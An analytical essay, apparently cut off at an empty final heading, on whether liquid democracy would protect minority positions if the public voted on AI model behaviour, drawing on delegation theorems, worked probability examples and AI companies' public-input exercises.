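# Does liquid democracy protect minority positions when the public steers AI behaviour?

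## Delegated voting and the public's say over AI behaviour

Liquid democracy is a voting system in which each person may vote directly or delegate their vote to someone else, who may pass it on. Some political parties have used it for internal decisions, and blockchain organisations use versions of it today. It is relevant to AI because the companies that build the largest AI models have begun asking the public how those models should behave, and some writers now want the public to decide rather than advise. Few people would have time to study every rule put to them, but delegation would let them take part without doing so.

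Liquid democracy also lets a few delegates accumulate many votes, and the effect on minority positions is hard to predict. A delegate with many votes might help a minority position win when it would otherwise have lost, or might ensure its defeat. As far as the public record shows, no AI developer has run a binding delegated vote on model behaviour, so most of the evidence comes from theory, voting platforms used by political parties, and blockchain organisations.

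### How delegation works

Ford (2020), in *A Liquid Perspective on Democratic Choice*, finds no standard definition of "liquid democracy" and traces the term's first recorded use to someone called "sayke" on a long-defunct wiki. Most of the ideas are older than the name, and Ford had proposed similar ones in 2002 as "delegative democracy".

Recent papers share a core definition of liquid democracy. *Liquid democracy under vote correlation* (2026) describes it as a system in which people vote or delegate, and delegation is transitive, so if a delegate also delegates, both votes pass to the next person. *Delegations as Adaptive Representation Patterns* (2025) adds that people can choose different delegates for different topics, change their choice later, and take their vote back immediately.

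A delegator is a person who gives their vote to someone else. A proxy casts their own vote and the votes delegators have given them. An active voter is anyone who casts a vote directly, whether or not they also cast delegated votes. A person's voting weight is the number of votes they cast, including delegated ones.

Suppose five people, Ana, Ben, Chloe, Dev and Eva, must vote yes or no on a proposal. Ana has no time to read it and delegates her vote to Ben. Ben trusts Chloe's judgement more than his own and delegates to her, so Chloe receives Ana's vote as well as his. Chloe is now a proxy with a voting weight of three, while Dev and Eva have a weight of one each. Ben is only a delegator because he casts no vote himself. Chloe votes no and the other two vote yes, so the proposal fails by three votes to two, although two of the three active voters wanted it. It would have passed if Ana and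 Ben had abstained.

Suppose Ben reads the proposal, takes his vote back before the count and votes yes. Under the usual rule, as set out in *Delegations as Adaptive Representation Patterns*, someone who votes casts their own vote plus any they have received, and someone who does not vote passes all of them along if they have a delegation in effect. Ana's delegation to Ben still stands, so her vote changes from no to yes without any action on her part. Ben casts two votes, Chloe drops to one, and the proposal passes by four to one.

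| Situation | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Dev | Eva | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana delegates to Ben, Ben to Chloe | 0 | 0 | 3 no | 1 yes | 1 yes | Fails, 3–2 |
| Ben takes his vote back and votes yes | 0 | 2 yes | 1 no | 1 yes | 1 yes | Passes, 4–1 |
| Ana takes her vote back and votes yes; Ben still delegates | 1 yes | 0 | 2 no | 1 yes | 1 yes | Passes, 3–2 |
| No delegation; Ana and Ben abstain | 0 | 0 | 1 no | 1 yes | 1 yes | Passes, 2–1 |

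With delegation the weights always add up to five, so each person still counts once. What moves is who casts the votes.

Being able to take back a delegated vote helps only people who are paying attention while they can still do it. *Liquid democracy under vote correlation* covers cases where people must commit their delegations before new public information arrives, for example when a delegation window closes before an audit or a security report. The same could happen with an AI model. Ana might delegate her vote in March and be unable to take it back when a damaging safety test comes out in April.

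Delegated voting differs from electing representatives in several ways. In an election, voters choose a legislator from a list of candidates to vote on every issue for a fixed term. A delegator can choose any willing participant, perhaps for one topic only, and can usually change their mind sooner than an election would allow. Each legislator also normally has one vote, however large the majority that elected them, whereas a proxy chosen by a thousand people casts a thousand more votes than one chosen by nobody. This difference in voting weight matters most for an outnumbered side because it allows a few active voters to outweigh many.

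In a referendum, by contrast, Ana and Ben would have had to study the proposal, guess, or lose their say. Ford says liquid democracy aims to come close to direct democracy while allowing for people's limited time and attention. Liquid democracy does nothing to improve the discussion before a vote, however, and *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) criticises it for settling who decides but not how they reason beforehand.

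### What the public might vote on

AI developers write down how they want their models to behave. Anthropic, which makes Claude, calls its document a constitution, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, calls its own the Model Spec, short for specification. These written principles have practical force. Anthropic calls *Claude's Constitution* the "final authority" on its vision for Claude, and *Claude's new constitution* (2026), which announced the current version, describes the text as a crucial part of training.

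OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) separates hard rules, which neither users nor the businesses building on the model can override, from defaults, which apply until someone asks for something else. Most hard rules prohibit things like contributing to catastrophic harm. Defaults cover matters such as tone and objectivity, though a user can set objectivity aside only by explicit instruction.

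People voting on principles might face a "persuasion question": *should the model refuse to write one-sided political persuasion, even when a user asks for it?* A yes would create a hard rule, one that a user's request could not undo. Reasonable people would disagree, with some worried about mass manipulation and others about a company deciding which speeches people may draft.

Deployment rules set where and for whom a model may act. OpenAI keeps its usage policies separate from the Model Spec, although the Spec contains extra safeguards for users under 18 and a few commitments about the company's own products. One example of a deployment question is whether the developer may offer the model as a tutor to children under 13 with no adult present. Parents and teachers would live with the answer every day, while most voters would not. Daly (2026), in *AI needs public oversight, not just corporate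 control*, uses a similar case to argue that a teacher deciding whether a tool belongs in the classroom has as good a claim to be heard as the people who built it.

Winning either vote would not by itself change what a model does. OpenAI acknowledges that its production models do not fully match the Spec, because training lags behind the text, can teach the wrong lesson, and never covers every situation. Anthropic acknowledges something similar about Claude. The tutoring decision would probably be easier to implement than the persuasion decision because it mostly concerns whom the company serves, not what the model has learned, though checking children's ages would be a separate problem.

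### What companies have asked the public so far

The first large efforts date from 2023. That May, OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023) announced ten grants of $100,000 for experiments in democratic processes for deciding what rules AI systems should follow. Nearly 1,000 teams applied. The winners built and tested tools including video deliberation, chatbots that drew out people's values and, from a team called Inclusive.AI, different voting mechanisms.

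OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (January 2024) reports that one team, Collective Dialogues, found in every session a small group who felt strongly that an AI assistant should never have to withhold answers to certain questions. Majority voting produced results that this group strongly disagreed with. The team's process looked for policies with support across political camps, and every guideline it generated with US participants won over 72% support among Democrats, Independents and Republicans alike. Many teams also found that opinions shifted often, sometimes from one day to the next, which is awkward for any system that relies on old delegations.

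Also in 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, which works on public participation in AI governance, asked about 1,000 Americans to help write rules for a chatbot. Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* reports that participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on Polis, an open-source platform where people vote on short statements and can add their own. The software identified two opinion groups, and the organisers kept only statements that cleared a threshold of agreement in both. This rule removed some disagreements entirely. For example, it excluded both a statement putting the common good above individual rights and one putting individual liberty above collective welfare.

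Anthropic then trained two small models, one on the public's constitution and one on the company's own. They did equally well on language and mathematics tests, and people found them about equally helpful and harmless. The model trained on the public's constitution showed less bias on all nine social dimensions of a standard test. This is decent evidence that public input can change a model's behaviour, at least at small scale. But the public's constitution also depended a good deal on the organisers' judgement. They screened participants for some familiarity with AI, removed statements they considered irrelevant or infeasible, merged similar ones and rewrote the rest into a form the training method could use. Both models were experimental, and at the time Claude used a constitution that Anthropic's employees had put together.

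OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports a later exercise in which about 1,000 people in 19 countries each ranked four possible responses to between 5 and 20 prompts. A separate AI model ranked the same responses by its reading of the Model Spec, and on average people agreed with it about 80% of the time. Disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The persuasion question therefore falls roughly within the areas where the public's views were furthest from the Model Spec.

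OpenAI then reviewed the proposed changes internally. It adopted some, deferred others and set others aside on grounds of principle or feasibility. It did not check the final wording with participants. It also said it would be less likely to accept a public proposal the higher the rule stood in the Spec's hierarchy, so public input had the least influence over the most binding rules.

Newer exercises have reached many more people without giving them more power. Anthropic used an AI interviewer to ask nearly 81,000 Claude users what they wanted and feared from AI. It published the results in March 2026, and its *Societal Impacts* page describes the work as a qualitative study. Meta had earlier run Community Forums, in which people discuss a question in small online groups. Its forums on generative AI in 2023 and 2024 drew more than 1,000 participants each. In *Democratic AI is Possible*, Ovadya,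 Redman and colleagues (2024) count those forums and Anthropic's 2023 experiment as initial steps towards democratic control. Tech Policy Press' *Toward Representative AI Governance* lists projects outside the companies that aim to feed public views into policy: a civic assembly on AI in Snohomish, panels in Utah and a programme called Engaged California.

In all of the company exercises, the company kept the final decision. None was a binding vote, and none used proxies. According to OpenAI's March 2026 account, any employee may propose a change to the Model Spec, and staff from across the company approve the final text. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of links between blockchain technology and AI, finds that decentralised governance has yet to see real adoption in mainstream AI.

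### The 2026 argument over who should decide

Public demand for a say in AI grew in 2026. Gold (2026), in *The public wants a say in AI development*, reported on a poll of 1,502 registered US voters in which Democrats and Republicans agreed that the public, not Silicon Valley billionaires, should decide the future of AI. Some caution is warranted because the poll's sponsor was a new organisation launched by Alex Bores, a politician the AI industry had opposed in a congressional race. Voters also ranked AI last among 13 issues. People who want a say in AI but care more about other issues would presumably make up a large share of the delegators in any real system.

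In *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, Austin (2026) objects that a handful of executives and officials were settling the rules in private. Austin's main examples are a voluntary accord that company leaders signed at the White House in September and a safety standards body that the leading developers were setting up and paying for themselves, with no public regulator overseeing it.

One answer is a citizens' assembly, in which ordinary people hear evidence and deliberate before making recommendations or decisions. Hélène Landemore, a political theorist who advised OpenAI's 2023 grant programme, laid out a staged version in August 2026 in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*. It starts with a quick worldwide consultation through the AI companies' own chatbots, moves to live online deliberation, and ends with local and national assemblies, ideally alongside referendums, that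 feed into a global assembly. A month later, Landemore and Tang (2026) went further in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, calling for an assembly independent of both the companies and national governments to set the pace at which the most powerful models advance.

*What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* proposes a narrower role for such a body. The assembly would state values and acceptable risks, set the limits of emergency action in advance, and judge afterwards whether institutions behaved legitimately. Specialists would still diagnose technical failures, because they can act quickly and handle sensitive information. Under this division, both the persuasion question and the tutoring question seem to be proper matters for the public, because each depends mainly on values.

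Sceptics reply that public-input exercises have had little lasting effect. *Why most efforts towards democratic AI fall short*, an essay from the Odyssean Institute, calls participation in OpenAI's grant programme purely advisory and compares the whole effort to market research. Landemore, who is more sympathetic to the idea, also concludes that the programme fell far short of what OpenAI's reach could have supported. In Landemore's account, Anthropic wrote its January 2026 constitution much as it had written the old one, with a small internal team, some outside experts and no input from Claude's tens of millions of users.

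OpenAI committed to altering its Model Spec after the 2025 exercise, and Anthropic's test model behaved differently, so the objection goes a little too far if it means that nothing changed. But the sceptics are right about power, because each company could have ignored everything it heard.

A binding vote would meet that complaint, but bringing one about might be difficult. According to McMullan and Frazier (2026), in *Who Writes the AI Constitution?*, a US law dictating what a model's constitution must contain would run into the First Amendment's protection of speech, so a company might have to bind itself. A binding vote would also make the minority's protection depend on the voting rule and on who holds the votes, whereas after an advisory survey a company can still choose to side with the minority.

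## What counts as a minority, and what counts as protecting it

In the theorems on delegation, "minority" has a narrow meaning. Gersbach, Schneider and Shahkar (2024), in *Effects of Vote Delegation in Blockchains*, consider a vote between two options, A and B. Each active voter favours A with probability p, strictly between one half and one, and otherwise favours B. Voters' preferences are independent, so one person's preference gives no information about anyone else's. Option A is the ex-ante majority and option B the ex-ante minority, where "ex ante" means "beforehand".

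Suppose there are three active voters with one vote each, and p is 60%. A wins if at least two of them favour it, which has a probability of 0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4, or 64.8%. B wins the other 35.2% of the time. With 101 voters and the same p, B would win only about 2% of the time, because the share of voters favouring A is usually close to 60% in a group that large.

The ex-ante minority is an option, B, and nobody belongs to it in advance, because every active voter has the same probability of favouring it. The definition also leaves out what delegators want, since p describes only the people who vote directly. If most delegators privately preferred B, it could be the more popular option among the whole public and still be the ex-ante minority.

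Suppose that, based on polling, each active voter has a 60% chance of opposing a rule against one-sided political persuasion. The rule is then option B, and its supporters are whoever ends up wanting it.

### Other kinds of minority

The ex-ante minority can differ from the side that gets fewer votes. In the three-voter example, B's supporters outnumber A's 35.2% of the time, so the persuasion rule could pass with the support of an actual majority. Delegation can also give more votes to the side with fewer people, as it did for Chloe in the five-person example.

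A small social group doesn't necessarily hold a minority position. On the tutoring question, parents of young children would be a minority of voters, but they might agree with most other people that an adult should be present, and so hold the ex-ante majority position. They might also disagree among themselves. The definition doesn't treat parents as a separate group, since it gives everyone the same p, and if most of them voted as a bloc, the assumption of independence would fail.

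Political theorists call a group that loses vote after vote a persistent minority. The participants in OpenAI's grant programme who objected to withheld answers could become one if the public voted on a long series of restrictions, since they would probably lose most of the votes. On the persuasion question as imagined here, however, they would be on the favoured side.

Being a minority under the ex-ante definition does not by itself make a group lose persistently. If the three-voter contest were held ten times with fresh, independent preferences, B would lose all ten only about 1.3% of the time. A persistent minority loses far more often because the same people keep facing the same opponents.

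*Counter-Majoritarian Democracy* (2021) argues that strict majority rule conflicts with political equality because it overlooks the power people have through numbers. The Banzhaf index, a standard measure of voting power, is the probability that a person's vote decides the result if everyone else votes independently and is equally likely to vote either way. By that measure, each member of a persistent minority has as much power as anyone else with the same voting weight. In practice, their votes may almost never decide the result, because the other voters do not choose at random.

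### Four meanings of protection

The weakest kind of protection is a higher chance of winning than under direct voting, where people who would have delegated abstain. Suppose two delegators join the three active voters, and each delegates to one of them at random without knowing their views. Two times in three, they pick different people. Any two active voters can still outvote the third, so B's chance stays at 35.2%. One time in three, they pick the same person, who then holds three of the five votes and decides alone, so B's chance is 40%. Overall, B wins 36.8% of the time.

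*Vote Delegation with Unknown Preferences* (Gersbach, Mamageishvili and Schneider, 2021) uses the same example but puts the chance of both delegators picking the same person at one in nine. It is one in three, because the second delegator has a one-in-three chance of matching the first delegator's pick. The correction makes the effect larger without changing its direction. Even so, B gains only 1.6 percentage points, which its supporters might not consider protection.

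A more demanding standard is that a position's chance of winning should match its support. If each voter has a 40% chance of favouring B, B should win 40% of the time. Drawing one ballot at random and letting it decide would meet this standard. Tossing a coin would let B win too often, because B would win half the time however few people wanted it. Direct voting in a large group lets B win too rarely, only 2% of the time with 101 voters.

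In their blockchain paper, Gersbach and colleagues show that B's chance of winning is also exactly 1 − p when one person holds more than half of all the voting weight. Here 1 − p reflects only outsiders' uncertainty about that person's opinion, so results over several votes can differ from those of drawing a ballot at random each time. Random draws would let a persistent minority with 10% of the voters win about one vote in ten. If the same person dominates every vote and dislikes the minority's position, the minority may lose every time.

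People who expect to lose may care more about influencing what the rule says. On the persuasion question, opponents of a ban might get an exemption for speeches that a candidate's own campaign requests. *Liquid Representation* (Voorbergen, 2024) gives an example based on LiquidFeedback, a platform for delegated voting where members can discuss and amend proposals before the vote. One citizen wants a fountain in the middle of a town square and another wants a statue there. Through discussion, they realise that a single structure could include both. A model with two fixed options cannot represent this kind of success, so the theorems do not cover it.

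A seat in a citizens' assembly gives people this kind of influence. Revel (2023), in *How to Open Representative Democracy to the Future?*, points out that under ideal random selection, every group has a proportional chance of being present. One Belgian body has 29 seats, drawn from 76,000 citizens and renewed every year and a half. Revel puts a person's lifetime chance of serving on it below 2.3%, so most people would have to rely on someone similar being selected. A group with a tenth of the seats could argue its case and still lose every vote by nine to one. Revel notes that proxies allow all perspectives to enter, but those with the most weight behind them could control the outcome.

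The strongest protection is a guarantee that no vote can impose certain losses. *When Should the Majority Rule?* distinguishes several versions. The US Bill of Rights protects individuals, while some power-sharing systems protect ethnic, linguistic or religious groups. Supermajority rules such as the Senate filibuster protect the interests of outnumbered legislators, though arguably not their rights. An AI developer could similarly declare that no public vote may remove a model's extra safeguards for users under 18.

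Voorbergen imagines a group that votes, without discussion, to imprison one of its members for life, to argue that a legitimate decision needs deliberation. Deliberation would give the accused a hearing, and perhaps a shorter sentence. But the group could listen carefully and still vote the same way, and only a guarantee that a vote cannot override would reliably prevent that.

A drawback of guarantees is that they also stop majorities from getting what they want. *Judicial review, plural weighted voting, and democracy* (Borgebund and Matravers, 2024) examines the argument that letting judges overrule legislators is like giving some citizens extra votes, because both sacrifice political equality in the hope of better outcomes. In *Reply to Critics of The Constitution of Equality*, Christiano sees less of a conflict, arguing that the principle of public equality that entitles everyone to an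 equal say also limits what a democratic assembly may decide.

The table compares some simple procedures, using three active voters and a p of 60%.

| Procedure | B's chance of winning | Does it match B's support? | Can B's supporters change the wording? | Does it block some losses? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct voting | 35.2% | No | No | No |
| Two delegators choose proxies at random | 36.8% | No | No | No |
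| One ballot drawn at random | 40% | Yes | No | No |
| Coin toss | 50% | No | No | No |
| Open drafting, then direct voting | Depends on the final wording | No | Yes | No |
| Direct voting within fixed limits | 35.2% on permitted questions | No | No | Yes |

### Values or correct answers

Whether B should win more often depends on what the vote is about. Gersbach, Mamageishvili and Schneider prove their results for votes on values, where nobody is mistaken and p is the probability that a voter prefers A. They then apply the same mathematics to questions with a correct answer. In these votes, everyone would want A if they knew the facts, so a vote for B is an error. Voters have only noisy evidence, and p is the probability that a given voter's evidence points to A.

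The second reading connects delegation to the Condorcet jury theorem. If voters judge independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong, a majority of a large group is almost certain to be right. In the example, one voter is right 60% of the time and a majority of three is right 64.8% of the time. Random delegation lowers this to 63.2%, because sometimes one person's evidence decides the outcome and the other two people's evidence is ignored. The 1.6 points that B's supporters gained under the values reading are additional wrong decisions under this one.

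B's gain is not automatically fair under the values reading. If active voters start with equal weight and delegation turns a loss for B into a win, more of those voters wanted A than B. Gersbach and colleagues accept that delegation can violate the majority principle in this way. Someone who thinks outnumbered people deserve to win occasionally may welcome this, but someone who thinks each active voter's opinion should count equally probably will not.

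The blockchain paper includes an example close to each reading. In one, members vote on a software upgrade that most of them want and a minority opposes because of the infrastructure it requires. In the other, they vote on whether to accept an incorrect transaction, and the minority may be malicious people trying to disrupt the system. The paper calls A "the preferred alternative" throughout and advises small communities with balanced voting weights against allowing delegation. This advice is sensible for incorrect transactions but less convincing for the upgrade, where members who cannot afford new equipment have a legitimate reason to vote no.

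One test of which reading fits an AI question is whether people would still disagree if they had all the facts. On the persuasion question, many probably would. Evidence about how much AI-written messages change votes might change some people's minds, but probably not those of people who object to company control over speech. The values reading therefore seems to fit better here, and giving the less popular side a somewhat better chance would not be an obvious harm.

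The tutoring question is partly factual, because voters could be wrong about whether children learn less, or come to harm, without an adult present. But parents who agree about the size of the risk might still disagree about whether to accept it. A single yes-or-no vote combines the two issues, so nobody could tell from the count how many of B's votes were mistakes.

Other questions have a correct answer that some participants might not want the group to reach. Suppose people voted on whether a safeguard reliably stops a model from helping with cyberattacks. Most votes for the wrong answer might be honest errors, but a few could come from people who hope to exploit the safeguard's weakness. Raising the wrong answer's chances of winning would be bad in either case. This supports the earlier proposal to leave technical diagnosis to specialists.

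Delegating to an expert does not remove the difficulty when a question mixes facts and values. *Liquid Democracy or Direct Democracy?* (2022) models an expert and two non-experts who may want different things, and finds that allowing delegation does not necessarily improve on direct voting. Counting the expert's own satisfaction can make delegation look better overall, but only because the expert likes having full control. A child-safety researcher acting as a proxy on the tutoring question might know far more than the delegators about the risks but care much less about affordable homework help.

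### Is unequal voting weight unfair?

The best-known philosophical defence of liquid democracy, Blum and Zuber's *Liquid Democracy* (2016), argues that it draws on more expertise than purely representative democracy and is more egalitarian. Valsangiacomo and Zuber's *Why a European Citizens’ Assembly Should Replace Sortition with Liquid Democracy* also argues that it is more egalitarian, because elections and lotteries both create a "vertical inequality" between a few people who decide and everyone else. Under liquid democracy, anyone can vote directly, and those who don't have chosen not to.

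The philosophers Blum and Zuber compare liquid democracy with elected legislatures, while the economists Gersbach and colleagues compare it with a direct vote in which some people abstain. Liquid democracy could therefore spread power more widely than a parliament does and still make the ex-ante majority less likely to win than a direct vote would. Blum and Zuber's comparison may be more natural for AI, since company staff currently make the final decisions.

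Valsangiacomo and Zuber also call liquid democracy perfectly proportional, because even a proxy with few delegations can take part. *Political Representation in Liquid Democracy* likewise argues that the system can reflect a population's divisions very accurately. This proportionality concerns who takes part and how much weight they have. A side with 40% of the weight still loses a yes-or-no question, rather than having a 40% chance of winning it. The argument also depends on delegators finding proxies who share their views. If they choose at random, as the theorems assume, the proxies' weights need not reflect what the delegators think.

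Blum and Zuber acknowledge that unequal voting power is a problem. They propose, in part, treating proxies as trustees, who use their own judgement on behalf of others, and requiring decision-makers to follow norms of good deliberation. A proxy with a thousand votes would then have to listen to objections and give reasons. This could help outnumbered people influence the content of a rule, but it would not reduce the number of votes the proxy holds.

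Critics doubt that freely choosing a proxy is enough to make the proxy's power legitimate. In *Liquid Democracy and the Problem of Authority*, Roumeas and Mikhaylovskaya warn that strategic delegation, unequal accumulation of votes and hierarchical pressure can undermine a fair procedure. Pressure is a particular concern if votes are public, as they are on LiquidFeedback. Public votes let delegators check how their proxies voted, but they also let managers see how employees voted. An AI company's staff might then find it hard to oppose a launch.

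Voorbergen offers a way to reconcile delegation with equal votes, at least in small groups. If Ana delegates to Ben and Ben to Chloe, we can think of Ana and Ben as copying Chloe's vote, much as people in a meeting might watch a trusted colleague before raising their hands. Each of the three still has one vote, and they have all voted the same way. Voorbergen thinks this works only where everyone can follow the discussion. In a larger population, proxies have to represent people who were not there, and it matters much more who the proxies are and whether they listen. This would clearly apply to a vote among a chatbot's millions of users.

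Voorbergen also discusses Landemore's worry about "super star voting", in which a few celebrities or well-known experts receive most delegations. One reply is that people can withdraw their votes. *Delegations as Adaptive Representation Patterns* argues that researchers have misjudged the danger by treating delegations as static, and proposes measuring influence across the whole decision process. That seems right for a community that votes often and pays attention. It is less reassuring for a one-off vote on a model's principles, where the result depends on who holds the votes when they are counted.

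A more radical reply is that equal weight is the wrong goal. *Proportionality in Liquid Democracy and Representative Democracy* (Ade, Michelini and Vigiani, 2022) starts from the principle that people should have more weight when a decision affects them more, partly because this protects minorities with a lot at stake. In the paper's example, five citizens decide how many runways a new airport should have. Bob lives next door and studies the question closely. Alice lives across the city and rules out only the largest design, while Dylan is indifferent. Alice and Dylan both delegate to Bob, who then holds three of the five votes. The same distribution gave Chloe sole control, but under this principle it counts in the system's favour.

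Ade and colleagues prove that in their model, liquid democracy always gives people with higher stakes more voting weight on average, while representative democracy sometimes cannot, whoever the politicians are. The proof assumes that people with more at stake become better informed, and that delegators know everyone's preferences and choose the best-informed person among those likely to agree with them. Both assumptions are doubtful for the tutoring question. A parent working two jobs may have a lot at stake but no time to read the proposal, while the company selling the tutor also has a lot at stake and has staff who can study the proposal full time. The children, who have the most at stake, would presumably have no vote to cast or delegate.

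## When all voters start with equal weight

Ade and colleagues assume that delegators know what everyone else wants, whereas Gersbach and colleagues, in their 2021 paper, assume that delegators know nothing about how any active voter will vote. Delegators therefore cannot tell active voters apart, and each delegated vote is equally likely to go to any of them. This assumption, called random delegation, suits a blockchain where delegators may see little more than a list of accounts. Gersbach and colleagues accept that it is an extreme case for ordinary democracies, where people usually know something about the person they choose.

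The rest of the model is as described earlier. Each active voter independently favours option A with the same probability p, and a coin toss settles ties. If k active voters favour A and l favour B, each delegated vote goes to an A supporter with probability k/(k + l).

In this model, delegation never raises the ex-ante majority's chance of winning and usually lowers it. Gersbach, Mamageishvili and Schneider (2023) describe this as delegation favouring minorities ex ante in *On the Impact of Vote Delegation*, the published version of the 2021 paper. Gersbach and colleagues prove a more general version in their blockchain paper, posted in 2024 and revised in 2025. It covers cases where every active voter has the same weight before delegation but delegators may hold different amounts. The result reverses when one active voter starts with more than half of all the weight.

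### Why delegation hurts the majority

Suppose Ana and Ben have both delegated to Chloe, the active voters are Chloe, Dev and Eva, and p is 60%. Chloe casts three votes, and Dev and Eva cast one each. The table lists every combination of people who might favour A.

| Who favours A | Probability | Winner under direct voting | Winner if Chloe casts three votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 21.6% | A | A |
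| Chloe and Dev | 14.4% | A | A |
| Chloe and Eva | 14.4% | A | A |
| Dev and Eva | 14.4% | A | B |
| Chloe only | 9.6% | B | A |
| Dev only | 9.6% | B | B |
| Eva only | 9.6% | B | B |
| Nobody | 6.4% | B | B |
| **A's chance of winning** | | **64.8%** | **60%** |

The winner changes in only two rows. A loses when only Dev and Eva favour it, and wins when only Chloe does. A is the more popular option, so it is more likely to have two supporters than one. The first case has a 14.4% chance and the second 9.6%, so A's overall chance of winning falls by 4.8 points.

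The general proof makes the same comparison for any number of people. It covers each group of active voters who can outvote everyone else after delegation, even though there are fewer of them. If only they favour A, A wins a vote it would have lost under direct voting. If everyone except them favours A, A loses a vote it would have won. For a group of s people out of n, the first case has probability pˢ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ˢ and the second pⁿ⁻ˢ(1 − p)ˢ. The second probability is larger when s is less than half of n and p is above one half, so each case in which delegation makes A win is matched by a more likely case in which it makes A lose.

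If Ana and Ben instead choose at random, they pick the same person only one time in three, which gives A the 63.2% calculated earlier. The 2021 paper's general formula gives the same result, so its mistaken one-in-nine figure affects only the worked example.

A single delegator hurts A more than two do. If only Ana delegates, one person casts two votes and the others cast one each, so the result is a tie whenever that person disagrees with both of the others. A's chance falls to 62.4%, because a coin toss now decides some of the contests it would have won by two people to one.

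Delegators who understood this might act on it. Suppose Ana privately wants B. Delegating at random raises B's chance of winning from 35.2% to 37.6%, so she does not need to find a B supporter. Ben wants A and would prefer that nobody delegated. But once Ana has delegated, he does better to delegate than to abstain, because a second random delegation raises A's chance to 63.2%. Gersbach and colleagues suspect that something similar happens in larger groups, with supporters of B having a reason to start delegating and supporters of A having a reason to join them once there are enough delegators. The researchers leave the proof to future work.

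The 2021 paper also states that A's chance always falls, which is slightly too strong. With exactly four active voters and one delegator, A's chance stays the same. One extra vote cannot overturn a three-to-one result, and after a two-to-two split, that vote is equally likely to go to either side, like a coin toss. The blockchain paper states only that A's chance does not rise, which allows for such cases.

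### Why equal weights are best for A

The mathematics behind the theorem predates its use for delegation. Shapley and Grofman (1984), in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*, consider people trying to pick the better of two options who differ in how often they are right. If their judgements are independent, the most accurate rule weights each person's vote in proportion to log(p/(1 − p)), where p is that person's probability of being right.

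In one of their examples, two people are each right 90% of the time and three are each right 60% of the time. A simple majority of the five is right 87.7% of the time, less often than either of the two best people alone. Giving each of the best two three times the weight of each of the others raises the figure to 92.7%. But if everybody has the same p, the formula gives everybody the same weight, and no other distribution can do better. In the equal-weight case, A therefore starts with the best possible distribution, and delegation can only preserve or reduce A's chance.

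The example also suggests that delegation could help A if delegators sent their votes to better-informed people. Campbell, Casella and colleagues (2022), in *Liquid Democracy. Two Experiments on Delegation in Voting*, tested this by letting some participants delegate to better-informed people and others abstain. Participants delegated more often than they abstained, and groups with delegation did worse than groups in which everyone voted or people could abstain. *Liquid Democracy or Direct Democracy?* describes an election in which each delegated vote goes to a random expert, so delegators don't have to choose one. Even then, heavy delegation has the drawback of replacing many independent judgements with a few.

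Unequal weights do not always reduce A's chance of winning. Shapley and Grofman point out that the same groups can win under very different weights. If Chloe has 49 votes, Dev has 49 and Eva has two, any two of them can outvote the third, so A's chance is 64.8%, the same as with one vote each. If Chloe has two votes and Dev and Eva have one each, A's chance is only 62.4%, although by the usual measures these weights are more equal than 49, 49 and two.

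This helps explain the simulation results in Shahkar's master's thesis, *Vote Delegation in a Voting with Weighted Majority Rule* (2022), which Gersbach supervised. Among ten active voters with randomly generated weights, A usually did better when the weights were more equal, but not always. A loses ground only when a smaller group can outvote or tie with a larger one, and measures of inequality are an imperfect guide to when that can happen.

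### What happens as more people delegate

In the 2021 paper's main numerical example, the number of active voters follows a Poisson distribution with an average of 20, and p is again 60%. The last column shows A's chance when nobody may cast more than two votes.

| Delegators | A's chance without a cap | A's chance with a cap of two |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81.4% | 81.4% |
| 1 | 80.8% | 80.8% |
| 2 | 80.4% | 80.4% |
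| 5 | 79.7% | 79.7% |
| 10 | 79.1% | 79.3% |
| 300 | 80.9% | 81.4% |

Without a cap, ten delegators raise B's chance from 18.6% to 20.9%. With 300 delegators, most of this gain disappears. Gersbach and colleagues prove that A's chance returns to its level under direct voting as the number of delegators goes to infinity.

The effect shrinks because random choices even out as their number grows. If 20 people receive ten delegated votes between them, at least half get none, while someone may get two or three. If they receive 300, each person gets about 15, usually give or take four. The weights then differ much less relative to their size, so a smaller group is less likely to outweigh a larger one.

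Strnad (2025) observes in *Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance* that abstaining has the same effect as dividing your vote among everyone who votes, in proportion to the votes they cast, because either way each voter's share of the total stays the same. This explains the limit, since a very large number of random delegations comes close to such a division and so has nearly the same effect as all the delegators abstaining.

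Close votes need the most delegations before the result reliably matches the majority among active voters. Suppose 11 of 21 active voters favour A and 10 favour B. Three hundred random delegations would overturn A's majority about 19% of the time, because A's supporters would receive only slightly more of them on average than B's. With 3,000 delegations, this would happen less than 1% of the time.

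The paper's table has no entries between 10 and 300 delegators. A rough calculation puts A's lowest chance, just under 79%, at around 20 delegators, when there are about as many delegators as active voters. More than a third of active voters then receive no delegated votes, while a few receive three or more. This lowers A's chance about as much as removing a fifth of the active voters from a direct vote would, so even at its worst, random delegation among voters with equal weight has a fairly modest effect.

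### What a cap changes

In the 2021 paper's capping procedure, a delegated vote that would push someone over the cap goes to another active voter who is still below it. Once every active voter has reached the cap, any remaining votes disappear. Gersbach and colleagues prove that delegation with a cap still favours the ex-ante minority. They conjecture from numerical examples that A does at least as well with a cap as without one.

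With a cap of two, Ana's and Ben's votes have to go to different people. The weights are always two, two and one, so A keeps its 64.8% and delegation has no effect. The capped figures in the table probably understate how much such a rule helps A, because the formula behind them limits the combined votes of each side instead of each person's votes. In the three-voter example, that formula gives A only 64%.

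With many delegators, a cap protects A mostly by discarding votes. Suppose there are 300 delegators and 20 active voters, each of whom can cast at most two votes, including their own. Only 20 delegated votes would count, and the other 280 delegators would have no say. Every active voter would cast two votes, so the result would be the same as if each had cast one. A higher cap would discard fewer votes but allow weights to differ more.

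People can also get around caps. *The Fluid Mechanics of Liquid Democracy* (Gölz, Kahng and colleagues, 2018) repeats an argument that delegators could coordinate outside the system and copy their preferred proxy's ballot. The proxy would keep the same influence, but the public would find it harder to see. On the persuasion question, a popular commentator could post a recommended vote online, and no cap on formal delegation would stop followers from copying it.

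### Chains of delegation

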